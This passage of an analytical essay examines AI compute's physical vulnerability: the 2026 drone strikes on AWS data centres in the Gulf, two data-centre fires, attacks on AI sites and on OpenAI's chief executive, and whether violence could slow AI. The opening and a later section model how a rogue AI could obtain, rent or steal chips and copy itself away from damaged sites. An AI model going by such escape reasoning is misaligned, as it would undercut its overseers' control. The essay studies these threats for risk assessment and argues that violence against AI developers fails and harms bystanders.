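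These results are rough. H100-equivalents measure computing power, but running a copy mainly takes memory. An AI that obtained 64 chips spread across 64 cities could not run a large model on them at a useful speed. The inputs also affect one another. After a huge attack, the owners of the surviving chips would probably guard them more closely, which would lower f, although a general breakdown of order might raise it. The total also leaves out home computers, which can run smaller models.

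### Who would host it?

Sceptics of runaway AI have an economic reason to expect a low f. Large models are expensive to host, and an AI without legitimate customers would have to compete for chips with companies and governments that have many. Those rivals can do the same paid work with equally good or better models, cheaper hardware and real contracts, so the AI would have trouble earning enough to rent the chips it needs.

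OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity rose from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That comes to roughly $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At that price, a 64-chip copy would cost about $1 million a year, and 310 copies would cost about $300 million. A small or secretive customer would pay more than OpenAI does. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year because supply was tight.

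The argument is convincing against thousands of copies of a very large model, but weaker against a few copies of a smaller one. Sixteen chips would cost about $240,000 a year at the same price, which many businesses and some criminals could afford, and a thief who steals computing time pays no rent. Models also become more efficient, so a given level of ability tends to require less hardware over time. But the best models improve too, and a rogue AI on modest hardware might fall further behind the systems that defenders use against it. Researchers have also directly tested whether AI systems can copy themselves to other machines at all.

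### Plans that would change the geography

Most recent construction has followed the existing pattern. At the end of September 2025, companies were building over 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds, about three-quarters of it in the United States, according to *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026). Proposals for later projects are more widely spread. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) puts North America's share of the power planned for new sites above 100 megawatts at 64 per cent in the first half of 2026, down from 80 per cent in 2025. The share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Some of these announced projects may never open.

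Companies spread computing across sites mainly because several medium-sized sites can often get electricity sooner than one enormous site. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Any protection against attack is incidental, and companies that build where power is available may end up with several sites in one region.

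Moving data centres also does not add chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that hosting more AI compute in Europe would probably leave the world total unchanged, because chip manufacturers are already producing close to their limit. In the formula, dispersal could raise s, the share that survives an attack, but would not change C.

Hardening means building a data centre to withstand an attack. Some companies have long run ordinary data centres in former bunkers and mines, but a gigawatt AI campus is far larger and so harder to bury or armour. If hardening delayed such a campus by a year, Carnegie's estimate, scaled up in proportion, implies a loss of over $5 billion, not counting the cost of the hardening itself. A company would accept that only if it thought an attack fairly likely or if a government paid.

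Data centres in orbit would be out of reach of anyone on the ground without a missile. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip, and Google announced a plan to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. These experiments are too small to affect the shares above. Data centres in orbit would also be vulnerable to states with anti-satellite weapons, which several have used to destroy satellites in tests. A broken chip is also much harder to replace in space than in a warehouse.

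## What happened when data centres were hit or burned?

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. Within about a day, another drone damaged an AWS data centre in Bahrain by landing close to it. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the drone strikes two days later. This was possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

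### Zones that failed together

AWS sells its services by region, and the UAE and Bahrain are separate regions. A region's availability zones, which are built to fail separately, are typically within about 100 km of one another, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. Christian (2026), writing for the research company TeleGeography, explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that customers have to arrange their own backups farther away.

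The first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, a common-cause failure. The third UAE zone kept running, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two.

Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a log of AWS's public status messages, lists the services that failed or slowed down. They included virtual computers rented by the hour, file storage, several databases, a service that runs short programs on demand, and the control panel customers use to manage everything else.

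The log also shows that services can recover before damaged buildings do. In Bahrain, AWS had moved traffic for most services away from the damaged zone about three hours after its first status message. After eight and a half hours, customers could again start and manage virtual computers in the other zones, while the machines in the damaged zone still had no power. In the UAE, where only one zone was working normally, engineers had to modify the file storage system to run on what remained. They repaired storage and one database first because many other services depend on them, and gave priority to the tools customers needed to copy their data out of the region.

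### From hours to months

Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew as the damage became clearer and the war went on:

| Date in 2026 | Region | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE | Several hours to reconnect the first damaged zone |
| 2 March, morning | Bahrain | Many hours |
| 2 March, afternoon | Bahrain | At least a day |
| 3 March | Both | A prolonged recovery |
| 30 April | Both | Several months |
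| 15 September | Both | Some data lost for good, with no date for full service |

Pingoru marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, but Amazon's later statements contradict this.

The damage itself caused part of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes damage from blast and fire, flooding from the fire suppression systems, and mechanical failures in the cooling equipment. Before customers could return, AWS had to repair the buildings, restore power and cooling, and satisfy itself and the local authorities that staff could work there safely.

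The attacks also continued. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and a fire broke out at a Bahraini facility linked to AWS on 1 April, according to Centrum.cz. In April the region lost a second zone and went completely offline. At the end of that month the United States and Iran were observing an uneasy truce, and renewed fighting could have undone any repairs. Replacement chips were scarce, and the Strait of Hormuz was still closed, which made it slower and more expensive to ship heavy electrical and cooling equipment to the Gulf.

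By 30 April, AWS had stopped charging customers in the damaged regions and was urging them to leave. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) counts 31 disrupted services across the two regions, while Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counts 37 in the UAE alone. Both cite the same AWS status page, and it is unclear why their counts differ.

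On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports. One of those two had been running normally in early March. AWS promised news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027. At the end of October, nearly eight months after the first strikes, Bahrain and parts of the UAE were still out of service, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have announced any further recovery by the start of December.

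### Who got their services back

Some customers recovered within a day or two. Careem, a Dubai company that runs a ride-hailing and delivery app, moved its systems to another region overnight and reported full service the next day, according to Centrum.cz. Kong, which sells software that manages connections between other programs, restored partial service on 2 March by switching to a backup region. It still relied on AWS, the damaged provider, to make the switch, and the AWS services it needed began to work only at 11 am Pacific time that day, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

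AWS says most customers in its UAE and Bahrain regions re-established their operations elsewhere. In the UAE, they restored backups or copied data they could still reach, according to an AWS message in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most of those in Bahrain moved after the first zone failed in March and before the second failed in April. They had several weeks' warning, which a single larger attack would not have given them. Amazon has not published how many customers lost data, or how much.

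Customers who stayed had few options after the whole Bahrain region went offline. MongoDB, which runs databases for other companies on AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that its users there could not move their databases or restore them from backups, and that data held only in Bahrain could not be recovered at that point.

The law often requires banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf to keep their data inside national borders. This is meant to protect the data from foreign access, but it can also make the data easier to destroy. According to Christian, these organisations could either stay and endure the outage or keep a copy abroad and risk a fine. He expects that governments may eventually have to allow foreign backups.

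### Did any AI lose capability?

All of Christian's examples come from the Gulf, although he writes of "regional and global disruptions". Three large banks in the UAE, two payment companies and Careem had outages. Most customers elsewhere were unaffected, because AWS has dozens of regions and runs them separately.

No AI developer is known to have reported losing a model, a training run or a significant amount of compute in the strikes. Such losses may have gone unreported, since companies and armed forces have reasons to keep them secret. The American military, for example, ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS and did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

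A surge of users explains Claude's outage on 2 March better than the drone strikes do, despite the close timing, although Anthropic has not published the exact technical cause. According to tbreak (2026), Anthropic traced the problem to its user-facing website and login systems, and developers who connected to the model directly could still use its core services. If the strikes had destroyed the chips that ran Claude, those developers should have had trouble too. A blogger, Vonng, adds in *Claude outage* that the AWS failures began much earlier than Claude's and that Anthropic spoke of "unprecedented demand".

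The effect on future AI capacity in the Gulf has also been modest. Companies continued to build more than $100 billion worth of large AI projects there without a broad stoppage, according to EnterpriseAM, though insurance costs rose sharply and the closure of the strait delayed some work. The boards of several international developers have become more cautious about new investment. The UAE is considering whether to spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country instead of building it all on one site in Abu Dhabi. Spreading it out would make it harder to disable in one attack, but would not change the first gigawatt, which is already under construction.

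### Iran's threats against AI sites

Iran has since explicitly threatened AI companies and infrastructure. In March 2026 its Revolutionary Guard named 17 American technology companies and the Emirati AI company G42 as potential targets. In the autumn Iran's security chief warned that data centres, AI facilities and communications cables in the region could come under attack in a new war with the United States, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and companies that help AI firms involved in military action against Iran.

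The security chief made the broadest threat at the end of November, telling CNN that if the United States ordered new strikes, Iran could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked AI data centres (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes the threatened crisis as worse than the Great Depression.

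Iran has shown that it can hit data centres in the Gulf, so the threat to the buildings is credible, but the predicted effect on American AI is much less credible. The first part of the UAE campus, due to open at the end of 2026, will draw 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 suggest that a one-gigawatt site has about 2 per cent of the world's AI compute, so 200 megawatts would be about 0.4 per cent, and less as the world's stock grows. Losing the first part of the campus would cost its owners a lot of money and deprive the Gulf of a new service, but American developers would still have nearly all their chips. Investors might react out of proportion to the physical loss, but the resulting financial crisis would not itself be a loss of AI capability.

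The threat will become more serious if the Gulf's share of the world's AI compute grows. By the same rough measure, a five-gigawatt campus would have held a tenth of that compute in late 2025, although the total will be far larger by the time anyone finishes building one.

### Two accidental fires

Accidents have also destroyed data centres in peacetime, when no war slowed the repairs. On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire in Daejeon, at the headquarters of the agency that runs data centres for the South Korean government. Workers had been moving the building's backup batteries. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed the equipment behind 96 government systems. The cooling also failed, and many more systems stopped when staff switched off servers to keep them from overheating. Officials first counted 647 halted systems and later raised the total to 709. These included postal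 services, identity checks and the main website for government paperwork.

The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working files. About 125,000 officials used it, and its 858 terabytes of data had no backup outside the building. The interior ministry said G-Drive's large capacity and low speed had made an external backup impractical. Staff could recover documents they had submitted for formal approval, because a separate system also stored those. Drafts, notes and reference material that existed only on G-Drive were lost. The personnel ministry, which had told its staff to keep all their work on G-Drive, was the worst affected.

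The other destroyed systems had backups of some kind, but recovery was still slow. Two weeks after the fire, the government had restored less than a third of the 709 systems, and it finished only around the end of December, about three months after the fire. Staff needed working machines to load the backups onto, but few of the systems had a second set of servers ready elsewhere, so engineers had to clean, replace or relocate equipment before they could restart many of the services.

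The earlier fire broke out on 10 March 2021 at the Strasbourg campus of OVHcloud, a French cloud company. It destroyed one of four data centres and damaged part of a second. The other two did not burn, but the whole campus lost power. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, counted 3.6 million websites offline.

OVHcloud restarted the two undamaged buildings in stages over the following weeks. It gave up on restarting the partly burned building after smoke appeared there later in March, and moved that building's surviving servers to other sites. Customers with a recent copy of their data elsewhere could start again on newly rented machines without waiting for OVHcloud to restore service. Facepunch Studios, which makes the online game *Rust*, had no such copy for 25 of its European servers and permanently lost the players' progress on them.

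Some customers lost their data even though they had paid for backups. Bati Courtage, a French company, had bought a backup service from OVHcloud, which kept the backup in the same building as the original, so the fire destroyed both. Bati Courtage sued, and a commercial court in Lille ruled in its favour in 2023.

### What would the same losses do to an AI?

In the Gulf, Daejeon and Strasbourg, data survived if a copy existed outside the damaged area, and the number of copies inside it made little difference. Model weights are well suited to this protection because they are small compared with what the fires destroyed. At 10 gigabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model to another country would take about 13 minutes, while copying all of G-Drive would take about eight days.

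A model still in training is more exposed because its weights keep changing. If the developer sends a copy to another region every six hours, a fire can erase at most about six hours of training, plus whatever was in transit. The bigger problem would be finding another large group of chips to continue training on. Careem could move overnight because it needed ordinary servers, which AWS had available in other regions. A developer that lost tens of thousands of closely connected AI chips might wait months to replace them.

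The recoveries also depended on the damage being small compared with the cloud capacity that remained. According to Christian, cloud companies opened 18 new regions in the Middle East between 2018 and March 2026. The strikes hit two regions, and customers could move to any of the others that the law allowed, or to Europe, Asia or the United States. If the attackers had destroyed half the world's cloud capacity, most customers could not have moved, however good their backups were, because the remaining data centres would not have had room for them. The recovery of most AWS customers is therefore weak evidence that customers would recover from an attack on that scale.

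None of these cases involved an AI that moves itself. Human engineers decided when to leave, obtained the new machines and checked that the services worked. Software could do some of this faster, and already shifts traffic between zones automatically. But in Bahrain in April, nobody could reach the machines that held the databases of MongoDB's customers. An AI on such machines would have been stranded too unless it had copied itself elsewhere before the region failed. To use the old machines again, it would have needed a ceasefire and people to repair the buildings and power supply.

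## What have attacks by individuals and small groups done to AI?

Between 2021 and the end of 2026, people apparently acting without government backing attacked, or allegedly planned to attack, data centres, power supplies, an AI company's headquarters and the homes of two people associated with AI. There is no public evidence that any of them interrupted an AI service or delayed a new model. Iranian drones and accidental fires have destroyed far more data centre equipment than any individual or small group. But the attacks endangered people, and two of them cut off electricity to tens of thousands of homes in Berlin.

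| Date and place | Stated or alleged aim | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021, Virginia | Destroy an Amazon data centre and most of the internet with it | Arrest before any attack |
| September 2025, Berlin | Disrupt a technology park | About 50,000 homes and businesses without power, some for 60 hours |
| January 2026, Berlin | Harm the fossil fuel industry | About 45,000 homes and 2,200 businesses without power, some for over four days |
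| April 2026, Indianapolis | Oppose data centres | Gunfire damage to a councillor's home |
| April 2026, San Francisco | Kill OpenAI's chief executive and burn down its headquarters | A burnt gate and damaged doors |
| June 2026, Arizona | Unknown | $148,000 of damage to an electricity substation |
| 2026, California | Attack AI data centres, among other targets | No known attack |

The aims come from prosecutors, court papers and letters claiming responsibility, and courts have yet to test most of them.

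### People in danger

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that less than an hour later, a 20-year-old Texan threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about 5 km away. The authorities say he also threw the petrol bomb. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* adds that he allegedly smashed the headquarters' glass doors and threatened to kill anyone inside.

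The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* reports that nobody was hurt at either place. But prosecutors accuse the suspect of trying to kill Altman and a security guard at his home. Officials have not said whether Altman was there.

Two days later, somebody fired a shot from a moving car outside the same house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun. That offence does not imply intent to harm Altman, so the shot may have been unrelated to AI.

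The motive was clearer in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 rounds into a city councillor's home on the night of 6 April and left a note opposing data centres. The councillor had supported one in his district. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) links the shooting to growing tension over building AI infrastructure.

Research on political violence suggests why attackers might choose such targets. Harm from AI, such as a lost job or a refused benefit, often involves so many programs, companies and departments that no one person clearly caused it. People may then direct their anger at whoever or whatever is visible, such as a famous executive or a councillor who supported a new building. This theory is based on historical comparisons and a few recent cases, and it does not predict how often attacks will happen. If the theory is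 right, attackers tend to choose targets for their visibility, which is a poor guide to how much an AI system depends on them.

### What the attackers expected

The man accused of the San Francisco attack allegedly came to kill Altman and destroy OpenAI's property. Losing senior staff might have slowed the company's research, but its existing models run in data centres, not in its offices. ChatGPT stayed in service when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman as chief executive in 2023. Reports of the 2026 attack describe no interruption to the company's services or research.

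In 2021, the FBI arrested a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. According to the US Justice Department, he expected to destroy about 70 per cent of the internet. He believed that government agencies used the servers, and he hoped to provoke a reaction that would turn Americans against their rulers, rather than to stop AI. An undercover FBI employee supplied him with fake explosives, so he never came close to damaging the building.

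A successful bombing could not have had the effect he expected, because Amazon had about a third of the world's cloud market at the time, spread over data centres on several continents, and much of the internet did not use a cloud company at all. Even the Gulf strikes of 2026, which damaged several Amazon data centres, left most customers elsewhere unaffected. A bomb in Virginia could still have killed people and caused a local outage.

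In 2026, American investigators looked into another alleged plot, to attack a sporting event at the White House. A federal complaint says members of the group also discussed attacking AI data centres, satellite communication facilities and a technology company in California. CBS News' *California man indicted following probe into threats against White House UFC event* describes charges of illegal gun possession and destruction of records against the ninth person in the case. The complaint is evidence that such groups now consider attacking AI data centres, but not that this group could have damaged one.

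The Arizona case is harder to interpret because nobody has publicly established a motive. On 21 June 2026, an explosion and fire damaged a substation in Mesa that supplies a nearby data centre. Prosecutors say a 23-year-old man caused them while trying to plant a bomb. He was severely burned and hospitalised in critical condition, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*. The substation's location near the data centre is weak evidence that he wanted to stop the data centre. Reports of the explosion mention no interruption there.

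### Who paid for the damage

The Berlin attacks had much larger effects than the American ones, mostly on people with no role in AI. In September 2025, arsonists damaged power lines in the south-east of the city. An anonymous letter claiming responsibility named a technology park as the target and listed AI among its industries, along with robotics, space and arms. The attack cut power to businesses in the area and to tens of thousands of households, whose loss the letter treated as an acceptable side effect.

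The attack of January 2026 hit the south-west of Berlin in freezing weather. Homes lost their heating, and hospitals and care homes relied on emergency supplies or moved people elsewhere. A letter in the name of the Volcano Group, a label that left-wing extremists have used for arson attacks around Berlin since 2011, condemned the electricity consumption of AI data centres. It apologised to the district's poorer residents, but not to villa owners, and said that the target was the fossil fuel industry and that blackouts were not the aim.

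Both letters complained about AI, but the attacks had no known effect on it. A power cut leaves chips and stored weights intact unless something else damages them, and data centres usually have backup generators. The January blackout covered only part of one city. The European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate in MUFG's newsletter, so even if the blackout had switched off every AI chip in the EU for four days, the world would have lost about 0.05 per cent of a year's AI compute.

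Attacks on shared infrastructure can seriously harm the public without harming the AI company that was the supposed reason for them. When a power line is damaged, a cloud company can reroute its traffic, but a household has only one connection and a care home's residents are difficult to move.

The Salt River Project, the utility that owns the Arizona substation, paid for the repairs. FOX 10 Phoenix puts the damage at $148,000, and KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) rounds it to $150,000. OpenAI spent about that much on cloud compute every five minutes in 2025.

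AI companies and data centre owners bear some costs even when an attack misses them. Bloomberg Government quotes an executive at Salute, a data centre services company, who saw "an incredible uptick" in enquiries about security in April 2026. Some sites use robot guard dogs. The enquiries followed the Gulf strikes as well as the Indianapolis shooting, so it is impossible to say how much of the extra spending individual attackers caused. Whether fear of such attackers could also change companies' plans or governments' policies is a separate question from physical damage.

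### What the courts did

The man behind the Virginia plot pleaded guilty in 2021 and received a ten-year prison sentence. His is the only one of these cases known to have ended in a conviction for attacking, or trying to attack, something AI might depend on.

The suspect in the San Francisco case has pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to AP, and he also faces federal charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. The suspect's public defender calls the incident "a property crime, at best", while federal authorities call it domestic terrorism and the local prosecutor describes it as a targeted attack on Altman.

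She also says he was suffering from acute psychosis. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it then. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The suspect warned of human extinction in his writings, but if the defence is right about his illness, they may not fully explain what he did.

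In Arizona, a grand jury indicted the suspect in October 2026 on charges including arson, burglary and weapons offences. He first appeared before a judge on 13 November, nearly five months after the explosion, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027. German federal prosecutors took over the investigation of the January attack in Berlin.

### How much can so few cases show?

Only four of these attacks physically damaged the premises of an AI company or a power supply that AI facilities might use: the two in Berlin, the one in Arizona and the one at OpenAI's headquarters. If each had a 50 per cent chance of interrupting an AI service, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that none of them did. If each had a 20 per cent chance, that figure would be about 41 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with a wide range of risks, even if one ignores the differences between the attacks.

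The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Police stopped the Virginia plot early, so it is weak evidence of what a more careful group could do. None of the known attackers worked for an AI company or a data centre, and an employee would have access and knowledge that outsiders lack. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats, from inside or outside the organisation, as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure.

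Some incidents may never become public. U.S. companies may have to report security incidents under more than 50 state data breach laws, or under federal rules such as those of the financial regulator, according to Bloomberg Government. But breach laws mainly cover exposed personal data. A company may not have to report a small fire that exposes no data and costs little, and it has little reason to publicize one.

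Even a public incident can be misclassified. In June, police in Mesa said a person had received an electric shock while tampering with high-voltage equipment, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*. That could have been an attempted theft, and prosecutors did not announce the alleged bombing until November. A summer count of attacks on data centre power supplies could easily have left the incident out.

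A small group could probably cause a serious local outage. The Berlin arsonists cut power to thousands of businesses for days, and a data centre without power stops once its backup supply runs out. An operator with only one site would then have nowhere to move its work. Larger companies may be able to move theirs to another site, but Bloomberg Government notes that they rarely get to practise this under real conditions, so a plan that looks sound may fail when they need it.

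A lasting effect on AI development is much less likely. In a brief power cut, a developer with regular backups would lose only a few hours' work, so Bloomberg Government's warning that even the slightest disruption to an AI data centre can have long-term consequences for training seems too strong. Destroying the chips would do more harm, but even the largest AI site has only about 3 per cent of the world's AI chips. The industry would add that many in about ten days at the growth rate of 2025, when the world's stock tripled, though the developer that relied on the site could wait far longer for replacements.

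## Could violence slow AI through fear or politics?

An attack that destroys little hardware could still slow AI if it frightened people out of the industry or led governments to restrict it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments ban it, argues that unlawful violence could not do enough of either to matter. He has a reason to distance his cause from violence, but he also wants AI development to stop more than almost anyone else does.

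### Yudkowsky's argument

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) starts from the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. A data centre in Iceland would then be as dangerous as one in California, so a ban has to work in every country.

He then argues that the industry can replace whatever an attacker removes. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would appoint someone else, and if Google gave up AI altogether, its researchers would move to other companies. If one researcher died, another would make a different discovery a few months later. A company's collapse would change little, because chip supply limits the industry more than the number of companies does. Other companies would still buy every chip Nvidia could make. Losing a site matters even less, since there is plenty of land for data centres.

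He also thinks partial success would not help. Preventing the construction of one coal-fired power station slightly reduces warming, but stopping 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death from superintelligence rather than save 5 per cent of people.

The claim about people is the easiest to dispute. Yudkowsky mentions the enormous salaries of AI researchers, which companies would be unlikely to pay if anyone could do the work. Losing a few of the best researchers could set one company back, but it would set the industry back much less, because rival companies work on similar problems. Altman's removal in 2023 was too brief to show how losing him permanently would affect OpenAI.

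His claim about companies holds as long as chips are scarce, as they were in 2026. If demand fell, a ruined company's chips might go unused.

If American companies all stopped developing AI, other countries would continue, but with far less hardware, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. The delay could be long. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on the attacks being small, as all attacks by individuals and small groups have been.

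Yudkowsky's argument also addresses people who want to prevent extinction. Someone who only wants to keep a data centre out of his own town does not need a worldwide ban, and Yudkowsky accepts that a state banning data centres might keep its electricity cheaper for a while. To persuade an opponent with local aims, he needs evidence that violence fails to win political concessions.

### What a short delay is worth

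Yudkowsky expects the loss of 5 per cent of research to delay progress by less than 5 per cent, because adding researchers does not speed up progress in proportion. In a simple model, the speed of research is proportional to L^λ, where L is the amount of research effort and λ is between 0 and 1. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

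Suppose superintelligence is five years away and 5 per cent of the world's research effort disappears for good. The delay is about three months if λ is 1 and about seven weeks if λ is 0.5. If the industry makes up the loss after a year, the delay shrinks to 18 days and 9 days respectively.

Even a seven-week delay could be valuable to someone who thinks a law is coming. Governments might act only when the danger becomes obvious, perhaps in the last months before a dangerous system is ready, and a few more weeks could then determine whether they act in time. Yudkowsky's comparison between dying now and dying slightly later omits this possibility.

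But an attack may also change the chance of a law, and this political effect matters more than the delay itself. Suppose governments have the same small chance of agreeing on a ban in each month of the five years. Seven extra weeks give them less than 3 per cent more time. If the attack also reduced the monthly chance by 2.5 per cent, for example from 1 per cent to 0.975 per cent, the gain would disappear. A reduction of half a per cent would cancel the gain from a nine-day delay. If the attack instead made a law slightly more likely, that increase could matter more than the delay.

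### Could fear spread further than the damage?

The fact that people can be replaced matters less if an attack on one person deters hundreds of others. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests an attacker might reason that people join AI companies for money and prestige but do not want to die violently. Some researchers might leave, and others might never join.

In the simple model, delaying a five-year path by one year requires a lasting fall in research effort of 17 per cent if λ is 1, or 31 per cent if λ is 0.5. Researchers in both China and the United States would have to leave faster than high pay attracted replacements. There is no public sign that the attacks of 2026 caused departures anywhere near that scale. A more sustained campaign might frighten more people, but companies can respond with guards, secret addresses and higher pay.

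Violence might also work as a signal. Someone who risks prison or death shows that he takes the danger seriously, which might persuade others to do the same. But the public may see him only as disturbed. A hunger strike also shows conviction, and the protester bears the physical risk himself. The signal may add little, because hundreds of scientists and other public figures have already signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction.

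A more ambitious argument for violence is that a coordinated campaign against much of the industry could work even though isolated attacks achieve little. If a fifth of all AI researchers were suddenly killed, the survivors might well be too frightened to continue. The usual reply is that such a campaign would be harder to organise than an international treaty. It would need thousands of people willing to commit murder or destroy property, and they would have to act almost simultaneously, before companies and police reacted. If each of 1,000 participants had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan, it would have about a 0.004 per cent chance of staying secret.

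Supporters of a treaty can work openly, begin with national laws and try again after a failed negotiation. Yudkowsky cites as a precedent the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility. But that effort followed the bombing of Hiroshima, and governments may be slower to act on a danger they have not yet seen. Rival governments must also agree to a treaty, and they may never do so. Nobody has measured whether a treaty or a conspiracy is harder to organise, but a treaty movement can benefit from partial progress, while a partly organised conspiracy mainly exposes more people to arrest.

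### The record of violent movements

Yudkowsky says statistics favour movements committed to nonviolence. The best-known figures are in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compares 323 major campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

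Stephan and Chenoweth argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often partly because more people will join a march or a strike than an armed group, and because soldiers and officials are more willing to side with people who do not threaten to kill them. When governments used violence against their opponents, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times more likely than violent ones to succeed fully.

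Most of the campaigns in the study aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The study left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement, which is a closer parallel to a campaign for AI regulation. Its list of violent campaigns came mainly from a database of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Throwing a petrol bomb at a house has little in common with either the violent or the nonviolent campaigns in the study.

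The way the researchers found their cases may also make nonviolence look more successful than it was. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that a peaceful movement crushed early may leave no record, whereas a failed armed revolt usually does. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reports that the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 South American campaigns missing from the researchers' data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

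Adding those 11 cases would lower the nonviolent success rate only from 53 to about 50 per cent, since the original data contained 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns. Lowering it to 26 per cent would take more than a hundred unrecorded failures. It is harder to tell whether nonviolence caused the success. Groups may turn to violence because their prospects are already poor, in which case they might have failed with peaceful methods too.

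In their 2011 book, Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for such differences with statistical models. Dworschak reran the eight models and found that in three, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant on its own, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. In his simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, also conclude that the data don't clearly support a large advantage for nonviolence, but they add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduces a newer version of the data, finds that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001.

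Research on terrorism covers groups that are more like small bands of attackers. Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, examined the 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only three of their 42 stated policy aims (7 per cent). Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets achieved none.

Abrahms used an official list to avoid picking out famous successes. But a group that wins has less reason to keep fighting and may never appear on a list of active terrorists, so the sample may be biased towards failure. Results also depend on what counts as success. The political scientist Robert Pape found that six of 11 suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 were followed by significant policy changes. Abrahms objects that Pape counted minor concessions, such as the release of one prisoner, and that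 ten of the 11 campaigns targeted the same three countries.

According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, terrorism largely fails as a strategy for political change but often succeeds as communication. Abrahms agrees that it often brings a cause international attention. An attacker who wants only publicity may get it, but a ban on superintelligence is a far larger demand than most concessions terrorists have won.

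A meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021), one of four reviews covered in *Do Protests Work?*, pooled experiments in which people read news articles about real or invented protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Reading about nonviolent protest increased support by 0.25 standard deviations, so the average reader was more favourable than about 60 per cent of the comparison group. Violent protest had a slightly negative effect that was not statistically significant (–0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from –0.19 to 0.12). That range is consistent with a modest backlash, no effect or a slight benefit.

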